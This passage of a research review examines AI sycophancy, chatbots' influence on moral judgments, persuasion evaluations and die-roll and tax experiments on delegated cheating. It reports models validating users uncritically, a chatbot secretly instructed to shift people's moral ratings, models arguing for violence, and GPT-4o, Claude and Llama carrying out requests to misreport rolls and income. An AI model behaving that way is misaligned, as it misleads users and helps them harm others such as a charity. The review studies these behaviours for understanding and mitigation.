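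But optimising for those scores had mixed effects. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, while choosing the highest-scoring of several replies reduced others. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so the researchers inferred that earlier training stages had probably contributed.

More recent data suggest that the preference for agreement is uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study from October 2026, examined three collections of human comparisons between replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often when the user was right. The collections differed much more on claims about morals or relationships that the grading model judged invalid. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on replies to their own prompts,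 the more agreeable reply had a 23.4-point advantage. The advantage was 3.4 points among paid workers who chose replies as if they had written the prompts, and in the third collection the less agreeable reply did slightly better. This fits the conjecture about people rating replies to their own prompts, but the collections also differ in their prompts, instructions and raters.

Replacing human raters with a model would not necessarily help. The Meta team had Claude Opus write grading criteria for 20 values chosen because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the criteria for supportiveness penalised replies that "challenge the user's position". After training on such criteria, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of test cases, compared with 36.9 per cent after training on opposite criteria.

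Some agreement also depends on the information a model has about the user when it answers. When the Meta team put a short profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. These results support OpenAI's suspicion that memory can make sycophancy worse.

### Sycophancy at each stage of training

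*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) argues that most sycophancy appears before the preference stage of training. Companies rarely release unfinished versions of their models, so the researchers used the SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families, whose developers do. They tested each version on three benchmarks, including ELEPHANT. The table gives the share of replies to ELEPHANT's advice questions that emotionally validated the user.

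| Model family | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (3B) | 22.0% | 80.0% | 75.5% | 74.1% |
| OLMo 3 (7B) | 26.4% | 83.9% | 89.5% | 88.7% |
| Tülu 3 (8B) | 29.9% | 64.9% | 61.2% | 60.7% |

In all three model families, validation is already high after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then lowers it slightly in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 and raises it by 5.6 points in OLMo 3. A SmolLM3 version from between pretraining and fine-tuning scores only 16.0 per cent, but it answers with raw reasoning text, so its score is not directly comparable.

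The base models' scores are too low, because more than half of their replies were incoherent or did not address the user's situation. Among the usable replies, the validation rate was 37 per cent for SmolLM3, 47 per cent for OLMo 3 and 44 per cent for Tülu 3. The rise during fine-tuning is still large when only these replies are counted for the base models, but for Tülu 3 it is 21 points instead of 35.

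The base models already accepted the user's framing of the problem in 80 to 86 per cent of replies to the advice questions, perhaps because a model trained to continue text learns to accept its premises. Preference training had a larger effect on some replies to Reddit posters whom the community had blamed, raising validation from 74 to 88 per cent in OLMo 3 and the use of indirect language from 67 to 83 per cent in Tülu 3. Across the three families and benchmarks, preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. OLMo 3's largest increase in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came in a later stage that rewards automatically checkable answers, which neither explanation would predict.

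Yang and colleagues also looked for the training data responsible by measuring how strongly each example activated an internal pattern associated with agreement. The four highest-scoring datasets in every model family came from supervised fine-tuning. This evidence is weaker than the benchmark scores because the pattern may partly reflect something other than sycophancy. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset, for example, consists of maths problems.

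Human preferences may also have shaped the models before the preference stage. Commercial models that had already been through preference training wrote a sizable part of the example replies, and the researchers can't rule out that SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 picked up sycophancy from those replies. Once a model validates users in 80 per cent of its replies, preference training also can't increase the rate much further. The models in all three families are far smaller than those behind the leading assistants.

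The two explanations are compatible, because raters can reward a habit that a model has already learned from examples. The GPT-4o episode shows that later changes also matter, since one update made an assistant already used by millions of people noticeably more sycophantic. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. If sycophancy comes mainly from example replies, the developers who chose them deserve more of the blame than the users whose ratings came later.

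### Is "sycophancy" the right word?

Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, think that calling a language model sycophantic misplaces the blame for its behaviour. A sycophant flatters someone important to gain an advantage. In ancient Athens the word meant a malicious accuser, but Germani and Spitale argue that it has always implied a purpose, which a language model lacks. They prefer to call models complacent, meaning that the models tend to leave the user's claims unchallenged. They reserve "sycophantic" for people, such as developers who deliberately make a product agreeable to keep its users. They worry that if we describe models as flatterers, we'll try to correct the model's supposed character and overlook the rewards that produced its behaviour.

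Researchers mostly avoid this mistake by defining sycophancy in terms of a model's output. Shapira and colleagues, for instance, define it as the probability that a model endorses a false belief expressed in the prompt, which implies nothing about motives. "Complacent" also describes only some of the behaviour. It fits a reply that tells the designer how to record an extra $1,200 without asking where the money came from, but not one that calls the user divine or urges an impulsive act, because there the model contributes something of its own.

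If Germani and Spitale are right, developers should reward models for correcting users and penalise uncritical agreement, whichever word people use for it. Shapira and colleagues had already worked out the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. In the worked example, it would subtract 0.20 from the agreeable reply's score, exactly cancelling the raters' preference. But training would need a reliable way to detect unwarranted agreement, which is difficult when users imply their position by choosing which facts to mention. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that developers should also check the example replies used in fine-tuning.

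The other remedy is to teach people to ask better questions. Germani and Spitale recommend asking for the arguments on both sides, or for the best objections to one's own view, and suggest that companies could add a "challenge me" mode. They also warn that teaching is not enough while companies profit from keeping users comfortable. The teaching would help people who want the right answer and don't realise that their question is leading. Someone who wants an excuse has little reason to ask a balanced question, and could use the lesson to write a more effective leading one.

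## Do the arguments matter? Experiments on moral advice and persuasion

If training rewards persuasive replies that agree with the user, assistants should become good at arguing for what their users already want. That would matter less if users ignored the arguments. If Kunda is right that people need support for the conclusion they want, a better argument should help them reach it. But some people may only want an answer they can rely on, and for them "yes, that's fine" would work as well as a detailed argument. Researchers have tried to distinguish these two possibilities, mostly by giving people the same advice with and without reasons.

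### The trolley problem

The trolley problem is a thought experiment in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by sacrificing one. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether such a sacrifice is right and got arguments both for and against it. They then showed these arguments to participants in an experiment with 767 people, according to bidt's *ChatGPT and the influence on moral judgement*. Participants tended to agree with whichever argument they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot.

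According to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, 80 per cent of participants said the argument had not influenced their answer. Yet when they reported what they would have answered without it, they still tended to side with the argument they had read.

That experiment could not show whether people followed ChatGPT's reasoning or only its verdict. To separate the two, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, gave 1,269 participants advice on a single dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others. The advice was for or against the sacrifice, came with a short justification or none, and was attributed to ChatGPT or a human moral adviser, making eight groups in all.

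Participants followed advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them, whether it came from the chatbot or the human adviser. Krügel and colleagues argue that a chatbot has no moral authority, so people can't be following it as they would follow an expert, and that although it can produce plausible arguments, these made no difference. They suggest that people follow advice because it gives them an easy way out of a dilemma. Both options look bad and choosing between them is unpleasant, so somebody else's answer lets a person stop thinking about it. On this view, chatbots worsen an existing problem by making advice so easy to get.

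An explanation reached by ruling out alternatives is weaker if some plausible ones were left out. Participants might also have taken the advice as a hint about what most people think, or assumed that the researchers had shown it to them for a reason. Because every group received advice, the experiment shows how far apart advice for and against pushed people's answers, but not what they would have said without it.

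The reasons may also have added nothing because anybody who has read the dilemma already knows the main argument for the sacrifice, that several lives are worth more than one. The data are from May 2023, when chatbots were still new to most people. The published version, *Justification optional* (2026), is more cautious than the preprint. In its full title, ChatGPT's advice "can still influence" judgments, where the preprint had "drives".

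### The uncle's laptop

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used everyday conflicts between a person's own interests and someone else's. These are much closer to the freelance designer's problem than trolley dilemmas, which people who ask an assistant about them rarely face. In one of the study's conflicts, a person has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds out it would sell for $300 online.

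The researchers had GPT-4o write four sentences in favour of each option. Its case for selling online was that the extra $100 could pay for education or a future upgrade, and that the uncle would probably see the decision as "a smart financial move". The model produced this fairly typical self-serving justification in response to a simple instruction.

In the first experiment, 189 people in the UK read either selfish or unselfish advice on six dilemmas and marked on a 100-point slider what the person in each dilemma should do. The selfish advice made their answers about 13 points more selfish than the unselfish advice did. Half of them believed the advice came from ChatGPT and half that it came from a philosopher with a PhD. They rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the supposed source made no significant difference to their answers. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures*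 (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, likewise reports that people trusted AI advisers less than human ones but still moved towards the AI's advice.

The second experiment tested whether a chatbot's track record matters. Its 490 participants first answered a dilemma, then chatted with "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o instructed to be either useful or useless. When one person asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version told them to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy at least three kinds of potted plant. Participants then read AdviceAI's advice on the original dilemma and answered again.

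People who had chatted with the useless version thought much less of it but followed its advice just as much. The published estimates imply that selfish advice moved answers nearly 18 points in the selfish direction after either kind of chat. Unselfish advice moved them between 6 and 11 points the other way. One likely reason for the difference is that most people start on the unselfish side, so they have more room to move towards the selfish one.

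In the third experiment, 663 people all received selfish advice, in one of three versions. The first gave the plausible reasons from before. The second recommended selling online and then only restated the facts, to match the length of the first. The third gave absurd reasons, for example that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200. The advice without reasons made answers about 7 points more selfish, and plausible reasons did not work significantly better. Absurd reasons made answers about 7 points less selfish, which the researchers had not predicted.

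Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as the advice "seems good enough". In their view, people check the advice for obvious nonsense and then accept the verdict without weighing the reasons themselves. This doesn't match participants' own accounts, since those who got plausible reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink.

Reasons may still have some persuasive effect despite this result. Going by the published averages, the plausible reasons moved people by about 10 points, compared with 7 for the bare recommendation. The researchers recruited enough people to detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is close to 9 points on this scale, so they could easily have missed a real difference of 3.

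The laptop case also has the same weakness as the trolley case, because the reasons are obvious, such as that $300 is more than $200. If participants had already thought of these reasons, reading them would add little, and the recommendation would be the only new thing in the reply. The designer's unpaid revisions are different, because the designer might not have thought of them as an argument for keeping the money. A fair test would compare a bare recommendation with reasons that people had not thought of.

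Even so, the third experiment suggests that a justification may not need to be good enough to convince Kunda's dispassionate observer. Participants seem to have treated the assistant's recommendation as if it came from that observer, as long as nothing in it was ridiculous. Simple approval would then be more useful than it looks to someone trying to justify their own decision. But these participants were judging what somebody else should do and had nothing to gain from the answer. The best evidence that such advice affects conduct is still the die-roll experiment by Leib and colleagues, in which participants could earn more money by lying.

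### Choosing an adviser by its reasons

People may care about reasons more when they choose whom to ask. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in the US and UK, and showed them three chatbots' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. One chatbot recommended the option the person's values favoured and argued from those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons the person cared about less. The third argued from the person's values but recommended the opposite.

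One dilemma was whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. The third chatbot would tell someone who puts family first that the extra money is a way of caring for the children. Participants picked this chatbot to ask for advice in 40 per cent of choices, 8 to 10 percentage points more than either of the others.

People who chose an adviser that disagreed with them may have been open-minded, or they may have wanted a convenient justification. For example, a parent who badly wants the promotion but feels guilty about it could accept it and say it was for the children's sake. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire rather than from participants' own decisions. Some people may have liked the "opposite" recommendation because it matched what they already wanted to do.

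The preference also weakened when participants imagined giving the chatbots new tasks. They wanted none of the three in 12 per cent of choices about a consultation, but in 38 per cent of choices about letting a chatbot act on their behalf.

### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

All of this advice was short and written in advance, or nearly so. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested live conversations and followed up with participants two weeks later. The 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong and averaging about 23 years old, rated how immoral eight incidents were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a poorly performing relative. In another, a teacher hits a sleeping student's hand with a ruler.

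After rating each incident, participants spent five minutes talking to a chatbot built on Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. For four of the incidents, the chatbot had hidden instructions to change the person's mind about the incident. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, a second chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs. Participants then rated the incident again, and 47 of them did so once more 14 to 16 days later.

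| Chatbot's aim | People in the analysis | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient | 47 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Stricter | 26 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| None (harmless topic) | 47 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The shift towards leniency, which matters most for excuses, was half a point straight after the chat. The shift towards strictness was more than twice as large, but it comes from only 26 people, because the others either gave no incident a low enough rating or missed the follow-up. Teng and colleagues planned a sample big enough to detect large effects. A study of that size usually misses smaller effects and tends to overestimate the ones it detects. The ratings straight after the chat and at the follow-up did not differ significantly, although the abstract describes the effects as growing stronger over the two weeks.

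Another problem is that the chatbot was instructed always to push ratings towards the middle of the scale. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time anyway. To check for this, the researchers looked separately at incidents that people had rated above 5 but had not discussed. Those ratings did not change during the session, so the immediate effect of the conversation looks real. But they had also fallen by the follow-up, so some of the apparently lasting leniency may have nothing to do with the chatbot.

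The abstract also states that the effects did not extend to punishment, which participants rated separately, but the detailed results are less clear. The chatbot shifted punishment ratings slightly at first, and this shift had disappeared two weeks later. Where it had argued for strictness, however, participants wanted significantly harsher punishment than at the start only when asked again at the follow-up. With so few participants, this could easily be chance. Arguing for leniency did not significantly change how much punishment participants thought the wrongdoer deserved.

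Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so Teng and colleagues infer that the participants did not notice the manipulation. This is weak evidence, since someone can like a chatbot and still notice that it is manipulating them. Asking participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have been a better test.

The persuasive chatbot had instructions to raise considerations through questions, such as what pressure the wrongdoer had been under or whether the harm could be undone, and never to ask for a different rating or reveal its aim. Participants therefore received no recommendation, but their ratings still changed. This suggests that considerations alone can influence people, as the laptop experiment suggests a verdict alone can. But the comparison group talked about cats and dogs, so the experiment doesn't show whether five minutes spent thinking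 about the incident, with a neutral chatbot or alone, would also have moderated people's judgments.

### What persuasion tests score

The content of the arguments does seem to matter in much larger experiments on political persuasion. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with various models, and measured how much their agreement with a political statement changed. Models were most persuasive when instructed to pack their replies with facts and evidence, but the same methods also made their claims less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual had only a small effect, as Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues note in their summary of the work in *Tailored to you* (2026).

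This is compatible with the laptop results, because political questions involve facts that people don't already know. A voter may never have seen the figures on hospital waiting times, whereas everybody knows what a promise to an uncle is. Facts can also have lasting effects. Landes and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which conversations with ChatGPT lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the reduction had not changed significantly two months later.

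AI developers also test their models for persuasiveness, but their tests measure different things. In OpenAI's ChangeMyView test, people judge how persuasive a model's arguments are. In its MakeMePay test, one model tries to get another to donate money. MakeMePay's results therefore depend on how well the second model imitates a person who doesn't want to give money away, and many researchers doubt that models imitate people well.

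*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a model will try to persuade, regardless of success. Its Attempt to Persuade Eval contains 600 statements, from harmless facts to calls for violence. The model gets hidden instructions to convince a user of one of them. A second model plays the user, whose initial belief in the statement is at most 20 out of 100. A third model judges whether the reply tried to persuade.

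Every model argued for all the harmless statements. GPT-4o also tried to argue for 59 of the hundred worst ones, which promoted acts such as human trafficking and torture, but it refused every time the researchers asked it to help carry out the same acts. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to argue for about 30 per cent of the worst statements, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused almost all of them. Developers have since replaced these models.

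The gap in GPT-4o's behaviour is relevant to much smaller wrongs. Its developers had evidently trained it to refuse to help with these acts, but had not trained it nearly as well to refuse to argue for them. An assistant might similarly refuse to write the designer a misleading note but still argue for keeping the money. The test doesn't show whether this happens, because none of its categories covers small private wrongs. It also reduces every reply to a yes or a no, so one weak sentence in favour counts as much as a strong argument. The researchers tried grading the strength of the attempts, but the model acting as judge couldn't do so reliably.

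A 2026 Google DeepMind experiment by Akbulut and colleagues studied reliance on advice. For five days, 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot that either had no information about them, had access to their earlier conversations, or had a profile based on a survey. How competent and close the chatbot seemed to them depended more on repeated use than on the information it had, though the type of personalisation affected how receptive they were to its advice. During a pilot, the researchers noticed the model making conversations increasingly emotional and changed its instructions to prevent this.

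| Test | Who receives the arguments or advice | What the score records |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg's political experiments | People with a view on an issue | Change in their agreement |
| OpenAI's ChangeMyView | Human judges | How persuasive the arguments seem |
| OpenAI's MakeMePay | Another model | Whether it donates money |
| Kowal and colleagues | A model playing someone who disagrees | Whether the reply tries to persuade |
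| Akbulut and colleagues, final task | People who have had five days of advice | How many impossible suggestions they accept |

### Persuading an opponent and supplying a willing listener

Most of these tests start with someone who disagrees, or at least has not asked to be convinced. In the Attempt to Persuade Eval, the user always begins opposed to the statement. Teng's chatbot always argued against the participant's first rating. In the third laptop experiment, participants began at 25 on a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (unselfish), and all of them got selfish advice. In the case of the designer with the duplicate payment, however, the assistant's arguments would support what the designer already wants.

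A measure of changed opinions can miss the effect on such a person. Suppose the designer is 80 per cent convinced that keeping the money is acceptable, and won't keep it below 85. An argument that adds 10 points would lead the designer to keep it. The same argument might move someone else from 10 to 30 per cent, which a persuasion test would score as twice the effect, although that person would still return the money.

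An argument has to overcome an opponent's objections, but a willing listener already wants to be convinced and may need only a sentence to repeat to the client, or to a partner who asks where the money came from. A weak argument can be enough for this, provided it isn't embarrassing, so a model that scores badly at persuasion might still be quite good at providing excuses.

However, a willing listener may need no help. To separate the effect of approval from that of reasons, researchers would have to find people who are leaning towards a real wrong and give some of them approval alone, some approval with unfamiliar reasons, and some neither. They would then have to observe what people do, because ratings on a slider don't measure behavior, such as whether someone returned the money.

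### Do people follow the advice they get?

The best evidence on what people do after asking an assistant about their own lives comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a problem with their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. A control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95 per cent returned to report what they had done.

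Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6 per cent said that they had followed the advice. GPT-4o also gives advice on hobbies such as gardening, and 59.5 per cent of the hobby group said that they had followed it. Giving the chatbot personal details about the user raised the figure for the personal-problem group from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent.

These numbers don't show how much the assistant influenced people, because someone can follow advice they needed no persuading to take. If the assistant recommended seeing a doctor to a person who already planned to, the visit still counts as following its advice. The conversations about personal problems also contained more advice than those about hobbies, which gave people more chances to follow some of it. The numbers come from participants' own reports, which may overstate how much advice they followed.

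People were not much more cautious when the matter was serious. Among those with the most severe problems, 62 per cent still reported following the advice, and there was no clear difference between low-stakes and high-stakes recommendations. But the study can't show whether they would have followed bad advice, because a filter checked every reply and replaced the 0.09 per cent that looked harmful. The researchers also did not ask participants to bring plans they felt guilty about.

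Two smaller findings bear on whether arguments matter. People were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which fits the idea that an argument adds most when the person hasn't already thought of it. Sycophancy overall had no clear connection with following advice, but flattery and validation did when Luettgau and colleagues looked at its components afterwards. Neither result shows cause and effect, because people influence the replies they get. Someone keen to make a change may prompt both more encouragement and more new ideas.

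Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but by the follow-up there was no difference between the groups. People who followed advice about a personal problem reported greater improvements in well-being than those who ignored it, but the same was true of people who followed advice about their hobbies.

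## Die-roll experiments on AI advice and delegated cheating

The experiments on moral advice mostly recorded opinions, intentions or people's own accounts of what they had done. Die-roll experiments measure conduct, because participants can earn more money by lying about the roll. Researchers have used them to test whether advice from an AI makes people lie more, and whether people cheat more when a machine reports the roll for them.

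### How researchers detect lies they cannot see

People roll a die in private and earn more for reporting a higher number. The task works like Shalvi's experiment with the die under a cup, but without the extra rolls. A six pays the most in the experiments below, but it paid nothing in the original version by Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi, as *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* (2026) explains. Researchers can't identify individual liars, so they compare a group's average report with the 3.5 expected from honest reports.

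Take the 213 people who received no advice in the 2023 experiment by Leib and colleagues. Their reports averaged 3.98. If the experiment were repeated many times with 213 honest people, the average would fall between about 3.27 and 3.73 in 95 per cent of cases, so luck is a poor explanation and some of them must have lied. To estimate how many, suppose that a share *s* of the group reports a six whatever they roll, and that everyone else is honest. The average is then

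$$3.5(1-s) + 6s = 3.5 + 2.5s$$

An average of 3.98 gives *s* = 0.19. At that value, about 33 per cent of the reports would be sixes, but only 21 per cent were. Many of the liars must therefore have told smaller lies, such as turning a two into a four. The average shows that a group lied, but not how many people lied or by how much.

The sums of money are small, but lying in the task seems to be linked to dishonesty elsewhere. Leib and colleagues cite studies in which people who lied more about the die were also more likely to travel without a ticket or miss work without a reason.

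### Advice to lie and advice to be honest

In the first advice experiment, described in *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), participants played in pairs. One player rolled a die and reported a number, and then a second player, who had seen that report, did the same. Both earned money only if their reported numbers matched, and they earned more for higher numbers. Before reporting, most of the first players read a short piece of advice written by either a person or GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

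Without advice, first players reported an average of 4.22. The average was the same with AI advice to be honest, but rose to 4.99 with AI advice to lie. A lie in this game could also benefit the partner, which gives players an excuse to lie even without AI advice.

In the 2023 experiment, 1,817 participants each reported a single roll, this time without a partner. A one was worth 50p and a six £3, and one participant in ten received the money. The researchers had asked 367 other people to write the advice. Some of these advisers could earn £3 if a reader reported honestly, and others if a reader reported a six. The researchers then trained GPT-J, a small, freely available model, on these texts and had it write advice of both kinds. After removing incoherent texts, they picked 20 human and 20 GPT-J texts of each kind.

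The table shows the results for participants who knew only that the advice was equally likely to come from a person or an AI.

| Advice | Average report | Share of sixes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 20.7% |
| Be honest (AI) | 4.00 | 21.9% |
| Be honest (human) | 3.92 | 19.3% |
| Lie (AI) | 4.59 | 32.4% |
| Lie (human) | 4.58 | 38.9% |
| *Expected if everyone is honest* | *3.50* | *16.7%* |

AI advice to lie raised the average reported roll by 0.61 points, or 15 per cent. This is a moderate effect, about 0.4 standard deviations, and it came from a paragraph written by a model far weaker than any current assistant. Human advice to lie had about the same effect. Telling participants that an AI had written the advice made no difference; their reports averaged 4.61. Participants who didn't know the source guessed it correctly in 401 of 803 cases, no better than chance.

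Advisers who were paid only for a six might have encouraged lying unusually strongly, so Leib and colleagues ran another test in which advisers earned whatever their readers earned. Most of the human texts and about half of the AI texts still encouraged lying. Average reported rolls ranged from 4.25 to 4.57, although the lowest was not clearly higher than the average without advice.

### Why did only the dishonest advice work?

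Leib and colleagues think the advice gave people a self-serving justification. Many of the AI texts resemble entries in Bandura's list. One included the line "it's not like you're hurting anyone", and another claimed that by reporting a high number "you yourself receive what you deserve". Someone who wants to lie can use such a sentence whether a person or an AI wrote it, which would explain why the source didn't matter. Advice to be honest provides no such justification, and people who already have an excuse can ignore it.

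The participants' ratings fit this explanation. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who had read advice to lie rated over-reporting as more justifiable than people who had read advice to be honest did (41 against 28). They also thought it more common (76 against 67) and more appropriate (34 against 26). But they gave these ratings after reporting their roll, and in a later revision of the paper, Leib and colleagues caution that people may have decided to lie first and adjusted their opinions afterwards.

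There is less support for the idea that people lied because they could blame the adviser. On a scale where 0 meant "I am fully responsible" and 50 meant an equal split, the average was 28 for AI advice and 27 for human advice. People who gave the adviser more of the responsibility did not report higher die rolls. People who read advice to lie felt slightly guiltier than those who read no advice, so the advice did not relieve guilt either. Those who read advice to be honest felt least guilty, even though they lied as much as those who read no advice.

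The advice could also have made lying seem permitted. The page introduced it as help with the decision, so some participants may have concluded that the researchers didn't mind if they lied. Several texts also stressed that nobody would find out. For readers who hadn't thought of that, the advice provided useful information rather than an excuse.

The honest advice may have failed for more mundane reasons. Without advice, the average was only 0.48 points above the honest level, so honest advice had little room to lower it, while dishonest advice had about two points of room to raise it. The average across all the groups that read honest advice was 3.96. With this sample size, honest advice could have removed up to about half of the lying without a detectable effect.

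Much of the advice to be honest was also bad. One AI text claimed that "the computer can see everything", which was false because people rolled the die at home. Another told readers to be honest and then to try for as high a number as possible. Some of the human texts were no better. A current assistant could write a far more convincing case for honesty, but nobody seems to have tested whether that would reduce cheating.

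The experiments on moral advice also can't show whether a bare "report a six" would have worked as well, because every text combined a recommendation with reasons. Participants weren't asked what they intended to do before they read the advice, so it is unclear whether it swayed people who were already leaning towards a lie or persuaded people who were not.

### Letting a machine do the reporting

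An assistant can also make wrongdoing easier by carrying out part of it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. In the first, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one to six cents for each, depending on the number reported. The rolls were the same for everyone and added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

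The researchers randomly assigned some participants to report the rolls themselves and others to leave the reporting to a simple computer program. Of those who delegated, some set rules for the program, stating which number to report for each possible roll. Others picked one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from: an honest set, one that sometimes exaggerated and one that contained only sixes. The rest turned a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

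| Who reported, and how | Honest participants | Honest share if people chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 95% | almost none |
| Program, following rules | about 75% | almost none |
| Program, trained on a chosen set of examples | about 50% | 33% |
| Program, given a goal on a dial | about 15% | 14% |

The last column, which is not part of the study, shows one reason these figures are hard to compare. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would usually have counted as a cheat. But the results don't look random. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of the cheats in the dial group cheated as much as possible. That is at least 28 per cent of the whole group, twice what chance would produce. The main results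 also held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how explicitly people had to ask for a lie. Someone who sets rules has to write "if the roll is one, report six", while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the program and never mention lying. This resembles moral wiggle room, because the vagueness lets people benefit from a lie without explicitly telling one. Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?* that people have a moral compass but delegating makes it easier to ignore.

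In a second experiment with 801 people, those offered a program could choose whether to use it. About half delegated whichever kind of instruction was on offer, although the researchers had predicted that more would do so when the instructions could be vague, because people would look for cover. Among those who delegated, the shares of honest people were almost the same as in the first experiment. People seem to have used vague instructions when they had them, without seeking them out.

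The dial may also have suggested that cheating was allowed, since a person might reasonably assume that a setting labelled "maximize profit" is there to be used. Relabelling the two ends "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit" didn't change the result, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because the researchers were still offering the option.

### Requests in plain words

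People usually instruct an assistant in writing, so in the next experiment 390 people wrote instructions for a person and for a language model, each of which would report ten rolls for them. Participants said that about 25 per cent of their instructions asked for cheating. That share matches the group that set rules and is far below that of the dial group. There was no clear sign that people asked the model to cheat more often than they asked the person.

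This weakens any claim that chatting with an AI by itself makes people dishonest. But the participants had watched short videos showing how a model would carry out honest, partly dishonest and fully dishonest instructions, so they had little vagueness to exploit. A request like "get my tax bill as low as you can" gives an assistant a goal in words, and may have more in common with the dial, though the study didn't compare them directly.

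The larger difference was in how often people and models complied with the requests. The researchers gave the instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 people, who could earn a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. They later added GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. When the writer wanted a six reported every time, Llama complied in 79 per cent of cases and the other three models in 98 per cent. About half of the people refused and reported honestly, even though it cost them money.

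Köbis and colleagues then repeated the test with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income, which was taxed at 35 per cent. The tax went to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from a charity that most participants said they supported. People wanted models to declare 82.9 per cent of their income on average, and human agents to declare 85.0 per cent. The difference is statistically significant but small, and outside raters who read the instructions didn't notice it. The researchers excluded 257 people whose instructions made no sense, mostly because they had misunderstood the task.

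The models were more cautious about taxes than about dice, but they still carried out around 60 per cent of requests to declare nothing. Across the two games, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating.

Someone who wants to cheat through another person therefore normally risks a refusal, but with these models that risk was small. Total cheating could rise even if people became no more willing to ask for it, because delegating would be easier and more requests would succeed. Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine can also leave more evidence. Kim's conversations with ChatGPT, for example, became evidence against Krafton.

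After doing the task both ways, however, 74 per cent of participants said they would rather do it themselves than delegate it in future, including most of those who had cheated. The researchers suggest always letting people do such tasks themselves, and avoiding controls that let them claim not to know what the machine would do.

### Which instructions stopped the models from cheating

The researchers also tried adding a message against cheating. They tested three, in increasing order of firmness:

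- a general reminder that dishonesty and harm "violate principles of fairness and integrity"
- a specific reminder that reporting the wrong number is a form of dishonesty
- a ban: "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances"

Each message appeared either in the system prompt or at the end of the user's request. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, mostly stopped cheating regardless of the message or its placement. In the die-roll task, the other three models still cheated in most cases unless the ban appeared at the end of the user's request. In the tax game, the two milder reminders also made most reports honest when placed there, except with Llama.

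The most effective message, a ban on the specific kind of cheating, is also the hardest to use. Someone who wants help with cheating won't add one, and a company that added bans automatically would have to foresee each kind of cheating and write a ban for it. A general appeal to integrity is easy to add everywhere, but it had little effect on the three newer models. Köbis and colleagues speculate that developers had trained these models more strongly to please users, but say the reason for GPT-4's better behaviour remains unclear.

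The models also gave the honest report when a firm enough message told them to, so their failure to give it otherwise did not come from misunderstanding what an honest report was. For the designer with the duplicate payment, this suggests that an assistant may recognise that a note to the client is misleading and still write it, unless its instructions address that kind of note.

### Does AI advice reduce the blame?

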